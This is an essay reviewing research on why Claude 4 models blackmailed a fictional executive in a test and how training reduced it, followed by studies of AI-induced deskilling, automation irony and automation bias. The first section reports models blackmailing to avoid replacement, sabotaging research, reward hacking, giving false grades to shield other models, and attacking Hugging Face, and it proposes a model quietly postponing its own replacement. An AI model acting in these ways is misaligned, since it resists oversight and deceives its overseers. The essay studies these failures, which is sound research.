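In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed the fictional executive Kyle Johnson, and how to stop them. They considered three possible causes: safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

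They mostly blame the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without the tools an agent uses, while the blackmail test gave the model an email account and let it act. They think Claude, in a situation its safety training hadn't covered, treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had most likely picked up those expectations from science fiction.

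One of their experiments supports the idea of a gap quite well. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct to a character called Claude, and that conduct only partly carried over when the model played a different character.

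Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs averaged over three tests:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations cut the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of them, 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a *user* had the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice did about as well with only 3 million tokens.

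In one of the advice conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The AI declines to pick a number because the people responsible for the grid should decide, but it helps him think through the risks. This is nothing like blackmailing an executive, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorised answers. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave.

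They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs. In many of the stories, an AI stayed calm and set sensible boundaries in an ordinary difficult conversation, and the narration explained its reasons. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than 22% because it comes from a separate experiment that tested only blackmail, on a model that had received only general chat training afterwards. Stories seem to have helped more here than they did with Tice and colleagues' small models. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the AI in the stories needs to be psychologically healthy or whether it's enough for it to be kind and ethical.

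The gains survived one kind of further training. The researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the versions that started out better behaved kept their lead. But a commenter on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* points out that this stage trained only harmlessness. One would expect an agent to learn to push past obstacles when it is trained to finish long tasks, and the experiment doesn't show that the gains from good stories would survive that training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

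Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence that the new methods work, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios built to resemble the test. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was not trained on such scenarios, so its score is better evidence for the new methods.

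### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Anthropic's public explanation was more definite than the experimental results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes the company as believing that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The article lists fan fiction about HAL among the causes.

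A forum post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, objects that the research is only vaguely related to this claim. (*Hyperstition* here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence.) The objection is mostly right. Kutasov and colleagues show that more good text reduces blackmail, and they have reasonable evidence that something in pretraining contributes to the behavior. But they never removed the stories about evil AI to see whether the blackmail stopped. Good text could reduce blackmail even if those stories didn't cause it.

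Claude could have learned blackmail from stories about people. In the test, it finds emails that reveal an affair, and it faces a deadline with no other way out. Human characters in crime novels resort to blackmail in similar situations. If Claude learned it from those stories, deleting every mention of HAL from its training data would change its behavior very little.

The harmlessness experiment is evidence against the idea that safety training caused the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out the training that teaches agents to complete tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and others on *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Learning to cheat led models into broader misbehaviour, which disappeared when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the association between cheating and being bad.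 The misbehaviour began with training but spread because of what the models had learned from text about the sort of character who cheats, so training and text can both contribute to the behaviour of one model.

The earlier blackmail results don't fit pure storytelling very well either. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson only when it had a goal to defend, though the scenario without a goal looks just as much like a film about a threatened computer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him far more often when it had concluded that the situation was real. That counts against the idea that Claude is knowingly playing a part. It doesn't refute the broader hypothesis, because a model can take its idea of how AIs behave from fiction without thinking it is in a story.

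Anthropic also built the models, designed the fix and ran the tests. Its explanation, that the fault came from other people's writing, is fairly convenient for a company, although Kutasov and colleagues admit that Anthropic's own safety training had left the gap. Outside researchers would need to repeat the work on other developers' models.

Even if the fix works, passing the blackmail test shows only that a model doesn't blackmail people in that test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can hide a problem without removing much of it. Anthropic says its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Claude Mythos Preview, which came after Haiku 4.5, gave false grades to protect other models' ethical refusals, and a blackmail test wouldn't reveal that failure.

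### Imitation or a goal?

One experiment would settle much of the question about text. Researchers would train three capable models that differ only in their training text. The first would be trained on all of it. The second would be trained without stories and essays about rogue AI, but with neutral writing about AI left in. The third would be trained without stories about human blackmailers. Researchers would then give all three the same post-training and test them in the Johnson scenario. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their small models cost about $35,000 to train. A model able to work as an agent would cost far more, so only a large developer or a government could easily pay for this experiment.

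A cheaper experiment would change the emails to make clear that Johnson has no say in the replacement, so blackmailing him can't prevent it. A model that pursues a goal should then leave him alone, while one that continues a familiar story may threaten him anyway. Another version could let the model postpone its replacement by quietly changing a date in a maintenance calendar. A model that plans toward a goal would have good reason to do this, even though it would make a dull film.

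The results could still be ambiguous, because the machines in stories also plan. HAL waits until Poole is outside the ship and Bowman has gone after him. A model that imitated HAL well enough would also choose threats that work and drop those that don't, and at some point imitating a planner differs little from planning.

Whether a model is imitating stories or pursuing a goal matters to developers trying to prevent the next threat, although The Next Web argues that it hardly matters to Johnson, who receives the same threat either way. If the model is imitating, developers can give it better examples, and they should expect the most trouble in situations that resemble the stories. If it is pursuing a goal, it may cause harm in situations that no story describes, and better examples may only change how it explains itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for information about an automatic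 scorer look more like they were pursuing a goal, since the attack doesn't resemble the plot of *2001*.

Some people conclude that AI models need better stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) includes *2001* among the frightening tales people have told the models, and compares this to parents telling toddlers mainly about the worst decisions in history. He wants to add stories of robots behaving well. Adding good stories has more support than removing frightening ones. Once the models in Tice and colleagues' study had good examples, removing nearly all other text about AI lowered the misalignment rate after post-training only from 9% to 7%. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers the wrong choice and rejects it, so a model may need to know what HAL did in order to learn not to do it.

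## Does relying on AI weaken people's own thinking and skill?

Better training text might make AI systems behave better, but it wouldn't help people who have become too dependent on them. Researchers have tested whether relying on AI weakens the thinking and skill of students, programmers and doctors, mostly in the past few years.

"Weaken" can mean losing a skill, never acquiring it, or doing worse for a while when the machine disappears. Deskilling covers the first two. In the third case, a driver whose satnav dies halfway home may be lost for ten minutes because he hasn't been reading the road signs, and then find his way.

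Researchers need only an afternoon to test for a sudden drop. To show a failure to learn, they have to compare learners who have AI with learners who don't. Loss of an existing skill is the hardest to show, because researchers have to measure experienced people before they start using AI and again much later.

### When the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 Americans, who were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. Then the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The other two experiments were similar, except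 that the third used reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the final three questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because people who were weak at fractions could get the answers from the AI. In the second experiment they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six, which is the better estimate for fractions.

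People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Those without AI had practiced more by the time of the test, which probably explains some of the gap. Liu and colleagues also suspect that an assistant that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow and they give up sooner. The skipping fits this idea in two of the experiments, but in the second the difference could easily be chance. Skipping is also a weak measure of persistence here, because people were paid the same whether or not they solved a problem, and someone who skips a fraction in an online survey might still finish a calculation at work.

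Within the AI group of the second experiment, results varied with how people said they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89%. This is weak evidence that asking for hints helps, because the people who ignored the assistant also scored well above the 77% of those who never had one. Ignoring an assistant can't improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably better or more motivated from the start, even though three easy screening questions hadn't shown a difference.

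The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have done so because they found the puzzles hard.

### An assistant that made people ask

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) also used fraction problems in *Designing Against Deskilling*, a study of 704 people in Britain. Everyone did ten practice problems, then took a six-problem test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for one.

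The researchers tried two ways of discouraging such requests. One was a short note after every practice problem that described how the person had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for on the next problem. The other was a points system that awarded ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, five if the assistant had supplied an intermediate result, and one if it had supplied the whole answer. The points had no cash value.

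| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Having the assistant did no clear harm by itself. The three-point gap between the first two groups could be chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a drop like the one Liu and colleagues found. The most likely reason for the difference is that fewer people took answers. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked for an answer, although the assistant never refused.

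Feedback seems to have helped. Maier and colleagues report the effect as an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of something happening (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) in two groups. With feedback, the odds of asking for a full answer were about half as high (an odds ratio of 0.47), and the odds of solving a test problem alone were about one and a half times as high (1.51). People solved about 65% of the test problems with feedback and 60% without it. With feedback, people who had just taken one answer took the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% without it, so the feedback may have interrupted a habit as it formed.

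The result is shakier than those ratios suggest. Maier and colleagues said in advance they would test only for an effect in the direction they expected, which is legitimate but makes statistical significance easier to reach. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and from 0.98 to 2.33 for solving, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. An ordinary two-sided test would have narrowly missed significance on both. Feedback also only brought people back to roughly where they would have been without AI.

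The points led people to use the assistant on fewer problems, but Maier and colleagues found no clear drop in requests for full answers and no improvement in test scores.

### Learning something for the first time

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with students still learning their subject. It involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of solutions, and others had no AI.

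*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that the plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In the exam, where nobody had AI, the tutoring group did about as well as students who had practised without AI, but the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The tutoring version, which people often cite as the trial's success, avoided most of the harm. It more than doubled practice scores but produced no detectable gain on the exam, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have overestimated how much it helped.

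Experienced workers also have to learn new things. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half the group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the programmers had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

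The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, but people often quote it as 17% worse, which makes it sound the same as the result from the Turkish schools. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs when an AI has written the code.

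Again, much depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. The best scores came from people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. The worst came from people who kept asking it to fix their bugs. This is limited evidence about how best to learn programming with AI, because the 26 users averaged only about four per group and chose their own methods.

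Telling people to hurry may also have encouraged them to let the AI do the work. But managers tell people to hurry too, so the instruction may make the test more realistic.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 programming students more than once. On one task, the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes and those with ChatGPT for 5.9. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line from the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. In a later quiz, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The ChatGPT users also did worse on the retention quizzes as a whole, which is more worrying than forgetting a line, because people can be expected to forget code they didn't write and few programmers need to recite theirs.

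### When AI helped people learn

Other trials found the opposite, that people can learn more with AI's help than with none. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help was small enough to be due to chance.

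Contractor and Reyes went further and gave people an ordinary AI assistant. Fan reports that their 211 participants took supervised tests without AI, and that those who had previously had access to the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; a gain of 0.27 would lift an average student above about 61% of students.) Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the AI to explain ideas, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

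In a third trial, Kumar and colleagues reversed the usual roles. People practised writing with empathy, doing all of it themselves, while the AI judged and guided their attempts. Fan reports a very large improvement of 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, with 968 participants.

People learn from the parts of a task they do themselves, which would explain nearly all of this. An AI that explains or criticises can therefore help, while one that supplies the answer takes away the practice. Fan thinks this explanation is strong but not yet established. Researchers have randomly assigned which version of an AI people use, but not how much thinking they do, and someone can read a hint as passively as an answer.

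More effort isn't always better. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only asked them questions to reflect on. Beginners often did nothing with the questions. A tutor that never gives a direct answer may therefore not help the weakest students.

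These trials measured people soon after they had used the AI. The longest follow-up that Fan cites is by Barcaui, who let some of 120 people study with an unrestricted chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, they scored 11 percentage points below people who had studied in the traditional way. The delay makes this important evidence, because forgetting in the first hour matters little if the knowledge comes back or if everyone forgets it within a month anyway.

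Research in this field calls for some caution. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards. Fan also cites a review that found substantial *publication bias*, meaning that journals and researchers had favoured some results over others. That review pooled studies of AI in mathematics teaching and found a benefit on average, so the unpublished results could as easily be disappointing for AI as reassuring.

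### What students do when nobody has assigned them

Researchers decide who gets the AI in a trial, but in ordinary use students decide for themselves, and many take the answer. Fan cites an Anthropic report on 574,740 student conversations with Claude, which classified about 47% as direct, meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Students handed over creating and analysing far more often than simpler work such as recalling facts. But the labels don't measure whether anyone learned less, since a student who has already written ten summaries may lose nothing by asking for the eleventh.

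A maths platform offers better evidence because it also tested what its users had learned. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions there. Fan reports that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem an AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. A general decline in mathematics would have lowered both sets of scores, so the most likely explanation is that many students were using AI when unsupervised and learning less as a result.

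Other things changed in those years too. FutureEd, an education think tank, points out that the June 2026 working paper has not been peer-reviewed. Rismanchian, whose data cover only mathematics, told FutureEd he was nervous that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening "in writing, science, everything."

Fan describes similar evidence on competitive programmers, whose public ratings track their performance across contests. Those who seemed to use AI as a substitute for practice improved less, while those who used it alongside their own work did not improve less. The first group may already have been losing interest in competing, which could also explain the difference.

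### Losing a skill one already has

Very few researchers have measured whether experts lose skill when they rely on AI, and the main evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had brought in such a system. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. If AI caused the fall, then in about six of every hundred later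 procedures doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of the drop. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods fell at different times of year. According to Margondai and colleagues, Ahmad pointed out in a published criticism that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and rushed doctors find fewer adenomas. Some other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly, though one might expect them to if the doctors had lost skill.

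A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure than adenoma detection.

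| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but most of that improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI and adjusted for differences between patients.

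This is only partly reassuring about deskilling. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced ones reached the final stage an average of about two years after they began, and one would hope that much practice had made them better. Perhaps AI slowed their learning, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no comparable doctors who worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage.

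The Polish and Norwegian results may conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. For the Polish doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. Both studies are consistent with a modest loss of skill, or with no loss if the Polish patients differed enough.

Longer-term evidence comes from an older technology, GPS navigation. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory than people who used it less, and declined faster over three years. But the cause may run the other way, because people whose sense of direction is failing have more reason to use GPS.

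### Brain scans and surveys

The most famous study of AI and thinking, the 2025 preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is one of the weaker ones. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Each person wrote for 20 minutes in each of three sessions over four months. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Margondai and colleagues report that after the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

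Headlines about damaged brains went well beyond this. Low connectivity during a task suggests that people were doing less of it, which they were. It doesn't show harm to the brain, just as a lower heart rate in someone who takes the lift instead of the stairs doesn't show harm to the heart. For evidence of harm, the researchers would need to find that connectivity stayed low when people wrote alone, and only 18 volunteers came back for a session in which they swapped methods. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither this study nor any other has established a lasting change in the brain.

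In a 2026 comment, Kohrs and colleagues documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat its results as suggestive at most. The finding about quotations is probably the most reliable part, because it matches what the programming students forgot.

A survey taken only once can't show whether people's thinking has declined. Lee and colleagues asked 319 office workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. The more confident the workers were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Trust might make people careless, or people might trust AI with easy jobs, such as tidying up an email, that need little critical thinking.

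Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, especially young people. Heavy use could have caused the lower scores, or people who dislike hard thinking could be more drawn to AI. In a study by Maier and colleagues, participants who said they enjoyed complex problems asked their assistant for fewer answers, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Both explanations could be true, and survey results would look the same whether one or both were.

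### Would people notice?

If AI made people worse at something important, they might not notice, and so might not cut back. Maier and colleagues point out that the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. This also casts doubt on what chatbot users tell pollsters. They are about twice as likely to say that chatbots help their creativity as to say that chatbots hurt it.

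People also misjudge what they gain from using AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 Americans to predict how long small tasks would take and had 836 others do them, either alone or with GPT-4o. The 24 tasks ranged from naming one Olympic medallist to summarising a long article.

People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. They accurately predicted how long tasks would take alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes but took nearly two minutes longer with it, mostly because they had to read a long and confusing reply.

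A faster model wouldn't help much, because GPT-4o took less than three seconds to respond on average, and nearly all the time went on writing the request and reading the reply. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a better one might write a clearer reply. Yu and colleagues also discarded wrong answers before comparing times, so their figures leave out any benefit from making fewer mistakes.

AI did reduce effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and people may have mistaken an easier task for a quicker one. This gives some support to Eliav's idea that delegation leads to more delegation, because people who hand over an easy task to save time lose the practice even when they save no time. But wanting less effort is a good reason to hand over a dull job, and someone who lets AI find ten synonyms for "enjoy" probably loses nothing he will miss.

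### Minutes, months and years

There is fairly good evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's thinking and skill over minutes and hours. People who take answers from an AI tend to do worse on their own straight afterwards, and they learn less of what they were meant to learn. The harm shrinks or disappears when the AI explains, gives hints or makes people ask for the answer.

Results over weeks and months are fewer, and they disagree. Barcaui found a loss after 45 days, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain after one week. Data from the maths platform suggest that students are learning less in ordinary use, and the two colonoscopy studies don't settle whether experts lose skills they already had. Researchers have not shown whether the AI systems people now use weaken thinking or skill over years. Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model of long-term decline, but they call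 the decline a hypothesis.

A trial that could settle the question would have to follow people at work. Researchers might recruit several hundred trainee accountants from many firms and randomly assign each firm to one of three rules for using AI. Trainees at some firms would use it freely. At others, it would give only hints until the trainee had made an attempt. At the rest, trainees would do one day's work a week without it. No group would go without AI entirely, because few firms would agree to ban it for years and few trainees would obey. Every six months for at least three years, all the trainees would prepare a tax return without AI, look for mistakes in someone else's, and try a kind of case they had never seen.

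Experienced accountants at the same firms should take the same tests, starting before any of them use AI, so that researchers can distinguish skills people lost from skills they never had. At the end, everyone would work without AI for a month. If their skills recovered within days, most employers could accept the temporary loss. If they didn't, a firm would need to know before it let its last experienced people retire.

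The trial would have problems too, because trainees use AI at home and change jobs, and the models would be out of date before the first results came in. Fan proposes a quicker study that would ask users for permission to link their AI records to tests they take alone, and would randomly vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or a judgement of their own attempt. This would cover far more people than any trial so far, but it would need the cooperation of the AI companies, which hold the records and might not like the results.

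## Can people still check and take back what they have handed over?

Keeping control of delegated work takes more than personal skill. Somebody has to notice when the machine fails, and enough people need enough time to do the work another way. An accountant who can still prepare a tax return by hand is not much of a safeguard if she never notices that the machine's returns are wrong, or if she notices but has 400 returns due on Friday. Engineers ran into both problems decades before language models existed.

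### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), describes how automation changes the job of an industrial plant operator. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't exercise. An experienced operator can change the level of a process smoothly with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and he starts without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes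 came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

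Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that those decisions are correct. He can't follow the computer's reasoning as it happens, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and Bowman and Poole face it with HAL's antenna report. A less skilled watcher would do even worse because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts Bainbridge's point, he wouldn't know what he was looking for.

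Her argument applies best to machines that act in real time, such as a nuclear reactor, which can go wrong in seconds. A letter or a piece of code from a language model stays on the screen until somebody reads it, so people can in principle check it. When they don't, it is mostly because they lack the time or inclination.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published the official account in 2012 as *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009*.

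Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aeroplane climbed and lost speed. In less than a minute it was stalling, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't identify the stall either. The aeroplane hit the sea less than three minutes later.

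The original fault was small. The first false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the engines worked normally throughout. If the crew had held the aeroplane's angle and thrust steady, they would probably have had time to work out what was wrong.

This is close to what Bainbridge feared. The autopilot flew the easy part and then handed control to the pilots without warning, at night, in turbulence, near the aeroplane's maximum altitude. Neither co-pilot had ever had in-flight training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The problem was more that the pilots had never acquired these skills than that they had lost them. Airline crews didn't fly by hand at that height, and the BEA concluded that training had not made up for the lack of practice.

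The BEA also lists other factors, and does not single out the missing practice as the main one:

- Airbus and Air France knew that ice could block the tubes. Air France had begun to replace them, and finished the first aeroplane only on 30 May, the day before this one took off.
- No message in the cockpit told the pilots that the computers had found conflicting speeds.
- When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the stall warning, so it stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, could start it again. At least twice the pilot reacted by pulling the nose back up.
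- Guidance bars on the display disappeared and came back, and may have encouraged him to keep climbing.
- The captain had left without clearly naming a deputy, and the less experienced co-pilot ended up in that role.

Some of these are faults in the machine's design. Even a pilot with a hundred hours of high-altitude hand flying would have had a warning that discouraged the right response. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so these two pilots were not unusually careless. The accident therefore supports Bainbridge's account of the takeover, but it can't show how much practice alone would have helped.

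### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, the opposite error from ignoring a correct warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

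| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The error rate in a hospital could be higher or lower. Users would soon stop trusting an AI product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and radiologists who know they are in a study may take more or less care than they would with a patient.

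*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

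That average understates the harm from the bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

But no group worked without AI. The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors took a similar test. Those using only ordinary resources scored 74%, about the same as the misled doctors in Pakistan. The cases and the doctors were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, some of the 14-point gap could come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice hurting the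 other.

The 2024 trial also found the reverse problem. Doctors who had a language model scored 76%, hardly better than those without one, though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Telling doctors to trust AI less would help the ones in Pakistan but hurt these, so doctors need a way to tell which answers to doubt.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to help doctors catch ChatGPT's mistakes. It involved 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a red, amber or green light for each answer. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the answers, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. Checking can evidently improve, but the colours came from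 three other language models, so the doctors were partly relying on other machines to decide when to distrust ChatGPT. This works as long as the models make different mistakes.

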